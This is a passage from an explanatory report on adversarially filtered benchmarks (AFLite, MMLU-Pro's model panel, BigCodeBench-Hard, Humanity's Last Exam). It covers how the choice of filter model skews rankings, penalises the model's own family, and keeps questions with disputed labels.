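Object size also affects the comparison of architectures. In the experiments that gave convolutional networks features borrowed from transformers, raising the input resolution from 224 to 320 pixels improved ResNet-50's accuracy from 7.0% to 15.5% and DeiT-S's from 19.9% to 23.6%, which cut the transformer's lead from 12.9 points to 8.1. One of the modified convolutional networks reached 22.3% at the higher resolution, almost level with DeiT-S. At least part of the transformers' apparent advantage was that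 they coped better with small objects.

CLIP gained nothing from zooming in on the centre, and Taesiri and colleagues suggest that it needs some background to recognise an object. Backgrounds can also mislead it. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a 2024 test designed to expose weaknesses in CLIP models. They classify animals photographed against common backgrounds reasonably well but do much worse when the backgrounds are uncommon. Their high scores on ImageNet-A therefore mean that they cope better with the backgrounds that defeated ResNet-50, not that they have stopped relying on backgrounds.

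## Four datasets filtered with eighteen different models

ImageNet-A used only one filter model, so its results can't show how a different one would have changed the test. Phang and colleagues made that comparison with language models. They filtered four existing datasets with each of 18 models separately, then scored all 18 on every filtered version. Because they started from finished datasets, they also had each model's score before filtering, a baseline that Adversarial NLI lacks.

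### How AFLite works

Their method was a version of lightweight adversarial filtering (AFLite), which Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced in *WinoGrande*, a larger replacement for the Winograd Schema Challenge. The original has 273 expert-written questions about what a pronoun refers to. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too large, and the model has to identify which object "it" refers to. Changing "large" to "small" reverses the answer. Models had reached about 90% on a variant of this test.

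Crowd workers wrote new pairs of such questions, and about 53,000 questions passed a check by other workers. The filtering had six steps:

1. Fine-tune the filter model, RoBERTa, on 6,000 of the questions and discard those questions.
2. Run RoBERTa once on each of the other 47,000 and save its representation of the question, a long list of numbers.
3. Train 64 simple linear classifiers to predict the answers from these numbers, each on a different random 10,000 questions.
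4. Score each question by the share of classifiers that get it right, ignoring those that trained on it.
5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 0.75.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until fewer than 500 questions reach 0.75.

If 50 of the 64 classifiers did not train on a particular question and 45 of those 50 answer it correctly, its score is 0.9, and AFLite will probably remove it in an early pass. RoBERTa never changes between passes, so AFLite does not retrain the filter model in the way Adversarial NLI does. It also needs much less compute than HellaSwag's procedure, which fine-tunes BERT again each time.

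Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) later gave the method a formal basis in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. If $\tilde{p}(i)$ is the score of example $i$ from step 4, the average score over the remaining examples $S$ estimates how well classifiers of type $\mathcal{M}$ can predict the answers from the representation $\Phi$:

$$\mathcal{R}(\Phi, S, \mathcal{M}) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \tilde{p}(i)$$

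An ideal filter would find the subset of a given minimum size with the lowest $\mathcal{R}$. There are too many subsets to check, so AFLite removes the most predictable examples a slice at a time. The value of $\mathcal{R}$ depends on $\Phi$, which comes from the filter model. An answer that is easy to predict from RoBERTa's representation may be hard to predict from BERT's, in which case filtering with the two models will produce different tests.

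AFLite left 12,282 WinoGrande questions. It removed one about a monkey who played with balls and ignored blocks because he found them "exciting". A model can solve this by matching a positive word with the object the monkey likes. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the final test, BERT 64.9% and people 94.0%. RoBERTa beat BERT despite being the filter model, but both had also trained on about 31,000 questions that AFLite had removed. When they trained only on questions that survived the filter, both scored at chance. Sakaguchi and colleagues don't report scores on an unfiltered test, so we can't tell whether being the filter model lowered RoBERTa's score.

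*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) objects that many of the surviving questions are not real Winograd schemas, and reports that slightly more than half have lost their twin. By then, a system called UNICORN had reached 91.2%. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4.

### Three filters on SNLI and one on ImageNet

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to both the training data and the development set of SNLI, using three filter models. One was ESIM, the older NLI model from the SWAG comparison, here with simpler word representations.

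| Model | Unfiltered SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM+ELMo | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

Every model lost at least 13 points under every filter, and all of them lost more under stronger filters. Filtering also shrank the training sets, to as few as 92,000 examples, but the smaller size explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random 92,000.

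Filtering in repeated passes also lowered RoBERTa's score. It scored 62.6% after repeated passes, but 72.1% when Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of examples in a single pass with one model.

RoBERTa's lead over BERT was 4.2 points when ESIM did the filtering, 9.6 when BERT did and 5.6 when RoBERTa did. The four-point difference between the last two is about the same size as the swing between the fully trained models on AdversarialQA. But RoBERTa ranked first with all three filters, and the models also trained on different data for each filter.

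The ImageNet results show little sign that filtering with one model puts its family at a disadvantage. Le Bras and colleagues used EfficientNet-B7 as the filter and kept 40% of the photographs. The fairest baseline is training on a random 40%, which keeps the amount of data the same. Against that baseline, EfficientNet-B7 lost 15.3 points, less than any other network tested, and still ranked first. EfficientNet-B0, a much smaller relative, lost 19.4 points, compared with 17.9 for ResNet-101, which had started at the same level of about 70%.

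### Every model on every filtered set

Phang and colleagues wanted to know how filtering changes a test, so they left the tested models' training data unfiltered. They ran AFLite on each dataset's training examples and used the same weak classifiers to predict the answers to the validation examples. Any validation example that reached the 0.75 threshold was removed from the test. No classifier was trained on the validation examples, and a pass could remove any number of them. In most cases the first pass alone removed more than half.

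The four datasets were SNLI, MultiNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Phang and colleagues chose datasets whose builders had not already used a filter model.

The 18 models came in pairs of different sizes or versions. They included BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA, BART, XLM-R (a multilingual relative of RoBERTa) and two generations of DeBERTa, a newer transformer. The weakest was a MiniBERTa pretrained on only a million words. Phang and colleagues fine-tuned each model three times for testing. For filtering, they fine-tuned separate copies three times on a small part of the training data and averaged the results.

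Filtering with stronger models lowered almost every model's scores on all four datasets. Most models score between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MultiNLI validation set. After filtering with the large version of DeBERTa v3, the best of the 18 models, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most scores stayed far above chance even with the strongest filters. Phang and colleagues suggest that the models had not mastered these tasks to the same degree, so the weak classifiers found fewer easy questions to remove.

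The weakest models, however, scored slightly higher on three of the datasets when the filter was strong than when it was weak. With a weak filter model, AFLite may remove the examples that simple tricks can solve, such as counting shared words, and leave those where the tricks give the wrong answer. Another weak model that uses the same tricks will then do worse than chance. A stronger filter model gets many of these misleading examples right, so AFLite removes them as well.

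### How far models fall when their own base does the filtering

To measure the same-family penalty, Phang and colleagues ranked the 18 models on each full validation set. They then compared each model's rank with its rank after a copy of the same pretrained model had filtered the set.

Models typically dropped several places, except for the weakest, which had no room to fall. No model rose on any of the four datasets.

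This is the most direct evidence so far that a filter model's pretraining affects which models do well on the resulting test. The filtering copy and the tested copy shared a pretrained base, but Phang and colleagues fine-tuned them separately, on different amounts of data. So the drop can't come from the quirks of one fine-tuned copy, which accounted for much of the difficulty in AdversarialQA.

Rank is a poor measure of the penalty's size, though. Seven of the models score between 89.1% and 90.8% on the full MultiNLI set, so one of them could fall several places by losing a point or two more than the others. The measure also covers only cases where the filter and the evaluated model are the same pretrained model. It doesn't show whether filtering with the smaller RoBERTa hurts the larger one, which is the more common situation when developers release a new model in an existing line.

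Filtering might also disproportionately lower the scores of all models about as capable as the filter model, whatever their family, and the results for the weakest models hint at this. The best control would be each model's change in rank under an equally strong filter model from another family. Phang and colleagues don't summarise that comparison, but they report that filtering tended to lower the filter model's own score more than other models' scores.

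### Bias or noise

The rankings were also unstable among models that did not share a base with the filter. On MultiNLI and SNLI, the strongest filters greatly distorted the original ranking. Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations.

The first is that filtering makes a test unreliable for comparing models, because their ranking depends on which filter model the builders chose. The second is that scores become noisy as they approach chance. On the two NLI tasks, models scored between about 35% and 45% on the sets left by the strongest filters. Eighteen models spread evenly over ten points would be only 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 examples remained, each score would have a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so many neighbouring models could swap places by luck.

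The differences between the datasets are consistent with noise. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher after filtering. But noise alone can't explain why no model moved up in the ranking when its own base model was the filter. Random changes would have moved some of the mid-ranked models up.

Both effects are probably real. Li found a similar mixture in a test that a panel of models had filtered. Most of the changes in ranking were among models that scored near chance or were descended from Llama 2, the family with the most votes on the panel.

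Close rankings can change even when no model filters the questions. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, selected the questions that least favoured particular model families. On four of five benchmarks, this reversed more near-ties than a matched random selection did, though no family gained consistently. A reversal between two close models on a filtered test is therefore weak evidence that the filter was unfair to one of them.

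### Stronger filters keep more disputed labels

Each validation example in SNLI and MultiNLI has labels from five people, at least three of whom chose the official answer. Phang and colleagues used these labels to check how much people agreed on the examples that AFLite kept. The table shows the average share of the five labels that match the official one.

| Filter model | MultiNLI, removed in first pass | MultiNLI, kept | SNLI, removed in first pass | SNLI, kept |
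|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full set) | – | 88.5% | – | 88.1% |
| MiniBERTa, million words | 90.4% | 87.2% | 89.8% | 85.8% |
| BERT-Base | 91.0% | 81.3% | 89.7% | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 90.8% | 75.4% | 89.7% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa v3 Large | 90.6% | 73.2% | 89.6% | 73.2% |

People agreed on the easy examples whichever model did the filtering, but their agreement on the kept examples fell almost steadily as the filter model got stronger. Agreement on the examples DeBERTa kept averaged 73.2%, which implies that two of the five annotators disagreed with the majority on between a third and two thirds of them. In the full MultiNLI development set, the share is about 16%.

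Le Bras and colleagues' human scores for filtered SNLI come from the same five labels, and their figure for the full set is also 88.1%, so the fall to 77.8% after filtering measures much the same thing. They took the fall as a sign that the remaining examples were somewhat harder for people, and acknowledged that AFLite may discard genuinely easy examples along with the biased ones.

This fits the theory of dynamic benchmarks, in which examples with unreliable labels accumulate among the models' mistakes. A better filter model makes fewer real mistakes, so disputed labels account for a larger share of the examples it gets wrong.

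In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) measured how much such labels can be trusted by collecting 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 SNLI and MultiNLI examples on which only three of the five original labels had agreed. The new majority differed from the official label for 25% of the SNLI examples and 32% of the MultiNLI ones. In one of these, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The official label is that this is definitely true, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said it might or might not be.

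Correcting the labels can change which model wins. On the disputed SNLI examples, BERT-Large beat ALBERT by 1.1 points with the official labels but lost by 4.3 with the new majority labels. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar reversal among newer models. On the disputed MultiNLI examples, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B led Meta's Llama 3.1 70B by 2.6 points with the official labels but trailed by 0.5 with the new ones. Neither study used AFLite, and both focused on the most disputed examples. But a filtered test has many more of these examples than an ordinary one, so its rankings are more likely to depend on them.

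Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the low-agreement examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues tried to separate ambiguity from error. Four annotators labelled 500 of the disputed MultiNLI examples and explained each choice. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. For 37.6% of the examples, at least one label lost the support of everyone who chose it. Yet an average of 1.5 different labels per example survived this check, so many of the disagreements were not mistakes.

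Deleting disputed examples would therefore also delete real ambiguity. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for these examples and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers, which is harder than choosing the majority label. Nie, Zhou and Bansal tested nine models on the disputed MultiNLI examples, and by their main measure all nine matched the spread slightly worse than a baseline that gives every label equal probability. The newer models that Madaan and colleagues tested did better, but their predictions were still much further from people's answers than two groups of people's answers were from each other.

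### A check on human-written tests

Phang and colleagues also tested their models on Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA, after fine-tuning them only on ordinary data.

About half of the models scored at chance on the first round of Adversarial NLI, while the stronger ones did significantly better. On the second and third rounds, most scored at chance except the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large, the base of the filter model in both rounds, scored well below chance, as in the original study.

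The results agree with those for AFLite, but they cover only two of the 18 filter models. Neither was among the strongest, and with AFLite the strongest filters distorted the rankings most. A similar experiment with human writers would require collecting a separate dataset for each filter model, which would be far more expensive than rerunning AFLite.

### Recommendations and limits

Phang and colleagues recommend scoring a wide range of models on adversarial tests, and they advise against using the filter model's own score to judge how hard a test is. They also want builders to check that a filtered test still covers the whole task.

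Combining several filter models might spread the penalty across families, but it would take more computation and wouldn't solve the problem of disputed labels, because all 18 filter models selected too many of them. Another option is to filter with a model that nobody intends to rank. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes using an embedding model, which turns text into numbers but doesn't answer questions, to run AFLite on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The order of the tested models changed little, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. However, AFLite left more superficial clues in the test than a method that targeted six known clues.

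Nearly all of the 18 models were encoders, which read a whole text and produce a representation of it. Phang and colleagues left out GPT-3 and other models that generate text one word at a time, the type behind today's chatbots. Those models are also usually given instructions or a few examples rather than fine-tuned on thousands of labelled ones. The same-family penalty could be larger or smaller for them, and the 18-model experiment doesn't show which.

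## MMLU-Pro and BigCodeBench-Hard: filtering by a panel of models

Phang and colleagues filtered with one model at a time. Benchmark builders can instead have several models answer each question and drop the questions that too many of them get right. This should shrink the same-family penalty, because the selection no longer depends on a single model. MMLU-Pro and BigCodeBench-Hard, two benchmarks from 2024, both filter this way, and Li has measured how much of the penalty remains.

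### The two panels

MMLU is a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. By mid-2024 most leading models scored 86% or 87% on it. To build a harder version, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, ran eight open models on MMLU and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. The panel was Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, the chat versions of both, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Yi-6B and Yi-6B-Chat, where 7B means 7 billion parameters.

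Half of the votes therefore came from Llama 2 models. The filter dropped a question only if at least five models answered it correctly, so any question that all four Llama 2 models got wrong stayed in, even if the other four models all got it right.

Wang and colleagues then added questions from three other sources, which the panel never voted on. GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra wrong answers to raise the number of options from four to ten, and experts checked the results. The finished test has 12,032 questions. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on it and GPT-4-Turbo 63.7%, although the two had been about a point apart on MMLU. The filter is one possible reason for the wider gap, since the options and some of the sources also changed. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo gained no advantage from having written wrong answers, but writing them may have lowered its score, as may have happened to GPT on HellaSwag.

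BigCodeBench is a set of 1,140 programming tasks. Its builders describe in *Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More* (2024) how they reduced it to 148. They first picked out 626 tasks that resemble questions programmers ask on the website Stack Overflow. Then they kept a task only if it met three conditions:

- It requires more than two software libraries.
- Its reference solution is longer than the average of 426 tokens (words or pieces of words).
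- Fewer than half of the models on the BigCodeBench leaderboard solve it.

The leaderboard had 96 models at the time of the announcement. Only the last condition depends on what models get wrong, so the panel had less influence here than in MMLU-Pro.

### One vote in a panel of four

Li illustrates the effect of a vote with a panel of four models that keeps a task if fewer than half of them solve it. The table shows how one member, A, affects whether a task is kept.

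| How many of the other three solve it | A fails | A solves it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kept | Kept |
| One | Kept | Dropped |
| Two or three | Dropped | Dropped |

A's vote changes the outcome only for tasks that exactly one of the other models solves. The panel keeps those tasks if A fails them and drops them otherwise.

Suppose that, of 100 tasks, 20 are solved by none of the other three models, 30 by exactly one, and 50 by two or three. The panel keeps the 20 and drops the 50 whatever A does. If A solves 4 of the 20 and 18 of the 30, the panel keeps 32 tasks (the 20, plus the 12 that A fails out of the 30). A solves 4 of these 32, so it scores 12.5%.

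If an outside model, U, replaces A on the panel and also solves 18 of the 30, the new panel keeps the same 20 tasks and the 12 that U fails. If A solves 6 of those 12, it solves 10 of the 32 kept tasks, or about 31%. A's answers haven't changed, but its score is 19 points higher because its results no longer affect which tasks are kept.

The general result follows from the same reasoning. Let $H$ be the set of questions kept when model $m$ votes, and $H'$ the set kept when an outside model takes its seat. Let $e$ be the number of questions in $H$ but not $H'$, and $l$ the number in $H'$ but not $H$. Model $m$ fails all of the first group and solves all of the second. If $n$ is the number of questions in $H$, $s$ is the model's score on $H$ and $s'$ is its score on $H'$, then

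$$s' - s = \frac{e}{n}\,s' + \frac{l}{n}\,(1 - s') \ge 0$$

In the example, $e$ and $l$ are both 6 and $n$ is 32, which gives the 19-point difference. No term on the right-hand side can be negative, so a model's own vote cannot raise its score for any panel, threshold or set of questions. In the extreme case of a single filter model, every question depends on that model's vote, and it scores zero.

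The identity compares one model's scores under two panels, so it doesn't imply that panel members will rank below other models. It also covers only the answers used in the panel's vote. If A answers the same tasks under a different prompt, or a model related to A answers them, the score could rise or fall. It falls if the new answers tend to be right and wrong on the same tasks as A's original answers.

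### How much a vote costs

To measure the effect, Li drew 100 random panels of each size from archived results and applied the two benchmarks' filtering rules. For each panel member, he compared its score when an outside model replaced it on the panel to its score when the same outside model replaced another member.

On BigCodeBench, a model lost 4.07 points by voting in a panel of eight and 0.39 points by voting in a panel of 96. As the panel grew, the loss fell almost proportionally, as one would expect if each vote decides fewer tasks in a larger panel. On MMLU, the loss was about a sixth as large with 64 models (1.03 points) as with eight (6.48 points).

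A panel member lost more points when other models from its family were also on the panel. When Li replaced a member together with those models, the additional effect was 0.09 to 0.25 points on BigCodeBench and 0.25 to 1.26 on MMLU. This additional effect did not shrink along with the member's own penalty. A larger random panel gives each vote less weight, but it also tends to include more models from the member's family.

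BigCodeBench has two versions of each prompt, so it can be used to test whether panel members also lose points on answers that weren't used for filtering. The Complete version describes the code to write in detail, and the Instruct version is a shorter request in everyday language. When eight-model panels filtered tasks using their Complete answers, members lost 4.05 points on those answers and 1.24 on their Instruct answers. Across panels of four to 64 models, and with the formats swapped, the loss on the other format was about a third (31% to 34%) of the loss on the format used for filtering.

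So about two thirds of the penalty is specific to the answers used for filtering, much as retraining BERT and RoBERTa with new random seeds recovered some of their lost score on AdversarialQA. The remaining third reflects weaknesses that persist when the wording changes, so a developer can't remove the whole penalty by rerunning a panel member with a different prompt.

The family effect was smaller. Li built eight-model panels with four members from one family, then replaced three of those four with similarly capable models from other families. He scored only models that had never voted, using the prompt format that had not been used for voting. When a family held four seats instead of one, its models scored 0.66 points lower relative to similarly capable models from families whose seats had not changed. The effect was detectable in six of the seven families, all but Mistral, and ranged from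 0.33 to just under one point in those six.

On a test of 148 tasks, 0.66 points is about one task. This is only part of the effect of having models from the same family on a panel, because even the mixed panel contained one such model. Li also assigned models to families by name, without checking how developers had built them.

### The Llama 2 models on MMLU-Pro

Random panels show the rule's average effect. To study MMLU-Pro itself, Li matched its questions to the original MMLU by text and found that 6,580 of the 14,042 MMLU questions had survived. The panel's original votes are not available, so he used archived runs of five of the eight filter models to check whether they did worse on the surviving questions than similarly accurate models unconnected to the panel.

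| Filter model | Extra loss on the surviving questions |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 5.36 points |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.02 points |
| Mistral-7B | about 1 point |
| Gemma-7B | about 1 point |
| Yi-6B | none (a gain of 1.06 points) |

The average loss was 1.68 points. Li repeated the calculation for 53,130 groups of five unrelated models, and none had an average loss as large. The two Llama 2 models lost the most, which is consistent with their family having four votes. The smaller one may have lost less because its score was closer to chance and had less room to fall.

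Yi-6B's gain doesn't contradict the identity. Filtering with Yi-6B's answers can't have raised the score of those same answers, but the gain was measured on answers from a different run, and it is relative to other models rather than to Yi-6B under a different panel.

The evidence is weaker for the questions as they appear in MMLU-Pro, with up to ten options. Li compared the questions that came from MMLU with those from other sources and found an average loss of 1.57 points for six filter models. But 687 of 5,005 groups of other models, about one in seven, had a loss at least that large. So readers of current MMLU-Pro scores can't assume that the filter models are disadvantaged by one or two points.

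### Who changed places

Li next compared how 75 models ranked on the surviving questions with how they ranked on all of MMLU. The 75 were the five filter models and 70 others not derived from them. Of the 2,775 possible pairs of models, 261 changed order, compared with 16 to 39 for random sets of questions from the same subjects.

Most of these changes were among models that scored close to chance on the surviving questions. The 31 weakest unrelated models, which scored below 40% on the full set, scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the surviving questions, where guessing gives 25%. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, only seven of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random questions. Phang and colleagues suspected that near-chance scores were also the reason strong single filters scrambled their rankings.

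The result changed when Li added 79 models that other developers had derived from the filter models, for example by fine-tuning. Now 36 pairs reversed by more than chance could explain, after correcting for the large number of comparisons. In every one, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B that had not itself voted.

These are 36 of 11,781 pairs, and no reversal between a filter model and an unrelated model passed the same statistical test. Perhaps the surviving questions are just harder, and harder questions would have hurt Llama 2's descendants anyway. To check this, Li drew random questions that matched the surviving ones in their mix of subjects, estimated difficulties and correct answer letters.

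| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Changed order | Range for matched random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated models | 1,191 | 113 | 46–63 |
| Two unrelated models, both scoring at least 30% on the surviving questions | 241 | 3 | 1–5 |
| A filter model and an unrelated model | 350 | 28 | 0–4 |
| A Llama-2-7B descendant and an unrelated model | 770 | 315 | 34–44 |

The Llama-2-7B descendants swapped ranks with unrelated models far more often than difficulty alone would predict. However, the matched questions were up to about two points easier than the real ones, and Li chose the 30% cutoff after seeing results.

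A more basic problem is that expert reviewers also removed questions. If the panel voted on the same 14,042 questions, it left 8,156, of which about 1,600 were later removed or reworded. MMLU-Pro's release doesn't distinguish the panel's deletions from the reviewers'. The losses are concentrated in the Llama 2 family, which suggests that the panel caused them, since expert reviewers have no obvious reason to favour questions that Llama 2 gets wrong, but Li's data can't prove it.

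### Small sets of hard tasks

BigCodeBench-Hard shows no comparable family pattern. Its builders noticed that models ranked differently on its 148 tasks than on the full set, and suggested that GPT-4o and an older GPT-4 "may be over-fitting to the easy tasks". Li compared 11,628 pairs of models and found that 935 changed order between the full set and the 148 tasks. With random sets of 148 tasks, 615 to 975 pairs changed order. The small number of tasks is therefore enough to explain the overall amount of reordering, but this doesn't rule out the builders' explanation for those two models.

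*Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More* also defends the subset by pointing out that it ranked four commercial models in the same order as a private coding leaderboard did. This is weak support, because a random ordering of four models would match the leaderboard's one time in 24.

Not all the tasks help rank models, either. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025), six models each failed between 68% and 77% of the tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard. All six failed 76 tasks and all six solved 14, so only the other 58 could affect their order. A score of 28% on 148 tasks has a sampling error of nearly four percentage points, much larger than any family effect that Li measured.

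Builders accept this loss of precision because a set of hard tasks can separate models that are almost tied elsewhere. For example, frontier models solve about 99% of the 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a software engineering benchmark. Its builders used model failures and expert checks to choose a Hard split of 51 tasks. Astra solved 46 of these and Gemini solved 30, though the two were tied on the other 591 tasks.

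Astra and Gemini differ by 16 tasks on both the full set and the Hard split. That is 2.5 percentage points on all 642 tasks but 31 on the Hard split, so a reader who sees only the Hard scores could easily overestimate how far apart the models are. If the failures used to select the Hard tasks included Gemini's, the split was bound to collect many of them, and their removal would partly explain why the models tie on the remaining tasks. Slow runs may also account for some of the gap, since 78 of Gemini's runs reached the 50-minute limit and 13 of those failed.

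### Questions that favour one family

A panel can disadvantage a whole family only if related models tend to fail the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of 349 models on a leaderboard with 12,032 questions, most with ten options. These are evidently the MMLU-Pro questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% for random choices. In a statistical model, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to this rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6.

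But accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they had different developers and architectures. As models improve, the questions that a panel of strong models gets wrong may be hard for every strong model, so an outside model may have less of an advantage over the panel.

Some questions favour one model family even when no panel of models has filtered them. Li describes a 2026 study in which Lee, Cho and colleagues compared descendants of Llama and Qwen, Alibaba's model family, that had the same total score. In five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the questions were substantially easier for one family than for the other. The researchers then sorted questions by two features that predicted which family a question favoured. On two of the benchmarks, this turned a near-tie into a gap of six to 11 points in either direction.

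*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* provides a way to measure this tendency for each question. Zheng and Yang model the chance that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly as

$$\Pr(Y_{im}=1) = \sigma\big(\eta_{im} + b_i + \delta_{i,f(m)}\big)$$

where $\eta_{im}$ reflects the model's abilities, $b_i$ is how easy the question is, and $\delta_{i,f(m)}$ is any extra advantage or disadvantage for the model's family on that question. The function $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. A question depends heavily on family if $\delta$ differs a lot between the family it favours most and the one it favours least.

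They kept the half of the questions that depended least on model family. They then checked how often the order changed between two models from different families that had initially scored within one point of each other.

| Benchmark | Close pairs | Changed order | Changed order with random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
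| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Choosing questions that depend less on model family added 24 points to the reversal rate on MMLU and 29 on MMLU-Pro. The effect was already large in the MMLU questions that the panel started with. The two tests differ in their answer options and question sources, so the small difference between the increases doesn't measure what the panel's filtering did.

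The cause of these family differences is unknown. Zheng and Yang had two language models label 250 pairs of questions by content, without telling them which question in each pair depended more on model family. No kind of content stood out among the more family-dependent questions.

*RankLLM* (2026) examined 35,550 questions with a pool of 30 models. A single model family accounted for more than 90% of the estimated difficulty in only 246 questions (0.69%), none of which were among the 1,000 hardest.

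This is compatible with the other results because the definitions differ. A question can be much harder for one family than for others even if that family doesn't account for nearly all the failures. The panel's composition also matters. A mixed panel would usually drop a question that only one family gets wrong, since most members solve it, but MMLU-Pro's panel would have kept it if that family was Llama 2.

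### What the remedies fix

Adding models to the panel reduces how much each model's own vote lowers its score. With a panel as large as BigCodeBench's leaderboard, this effect is too small to matter for most comparisons. But a large panel doesn't remove the effect of votes from related models, and it can't make up for weak members. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov removed legal exam questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer from the options alone. Haiku then scored 20.4% without seeing the questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5%. Sonnet 4.6, a larger model from Haiku's developer, also kept some of its ability to answer from the options alone. More models of Haiku's strength might have missed the same clues in the options.

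Using a panel of models from several families addresses the problem that MMLU-Pro had. In Li's experiment, it reduced the disadvantage of the family the panel had been concentrated in, while the families that gained places on the panel generally lost no more than about a quarter of a point. Li didn't test whether the resulting rankings were more accurate. Family names can also be a poor guide to how different two models are. On another leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

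Another option is to choose questions with one group of models and score a different group. Zheng and Yang did this by splitting the people and organisations that had uploaded models into two halves, so no model could influence the choice of questions it was scored on. But one uploader's Llama 2 derivative could still help choose the questions for another's, so removing family effects would also require splitting the models by ancestry.

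The easiest remedy is disclosure. Li recommends that builders name the panel models and their families, state the voting rule and how it handles ties, and publish each model's result on each question. Anyone comparing models should report results for panel models and other models from their families separately, and say whether the scored answers are the same ones used in the vote.

MMLU-Pro meets part of this standard. Its paper names all eight filter models and gives the threshold, so Li could identify the Llama 2 family's role. With the original votes, he could also have rerun the filter without Llama 2 and separated the filter's deletions from the human reviewers'. BigCodeBench publishes results for each task, but its builders describe the Hard subset's panel only as all the models evaluated on the leaderboard. They also say they can update the subset as new models arrive, and each update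 would need its own list of the models that voted.

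## Humanity's Last Exam and later tests filtered against commercial models

MMLU-Pro's panel consisted of small open models, which anyone can download and run again. Builders who want questions that the strongest models get wrong usually have to filter with commercial models, which are available only through the developer's service. They can't keep a copy of such a model or see how the developer trained it.

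### TruthfulQA, filtered with GPT-3

An early case is *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of 817 questions written to elicit common falsehoods from a model. The builders wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, sampled several answers to each from GPT-3, and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned about GPT-3 to write 380 more, which they did not filter.

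Separating the two parts helps test whether the filter mainly selected for GPT-3's own quirks. If it did, GPT-3 should do worse relative to other models on the 437 filtered questions than on the 380 unfiltered ones. However, the paper's main results combine both parts, and the unfiltered part isn't a neutral baseline because its writers already knew what fooled GPT-3.

The questions may also be difficult for models other than GPT-3, because the builders were looking for "imitative falsehoods", false statements that are likely given a model's training text. Models that learned from similar web pages should share many of these, whichever company trained them. But *TruthfulQA* also warns that the procedure may exploit other weaknesses, which could be specific to GPT-3.

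### How Humanity's Last Exam screened its questions

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions, most at graduate level or beyond, and a further private set. Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), after models had passed 90% on MMLU. *Nature* published a later version of the paper as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best 550 questions.

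Humanity's Last Exam first tested each question on commercial models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing, which allows for lucky guesses. For example, if six models answer a question with five options, one correct answer (17%) is below the 20% expected from guessing, so the question passes, but two correct answers (33%) rule it out.

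The collection was adversarial because contributors could revise a question after seeing the models' answers. The organisers encouraged them to change details such as the number of options when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Expert reviewers cut these to 6,000 candidates and then to the final set.

### Low scores by design

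The *Nature* version gives these scores:

| Model | Role | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Screening | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Screening | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Screening | 4.6% |
| o1 | Screening | 8.0% |
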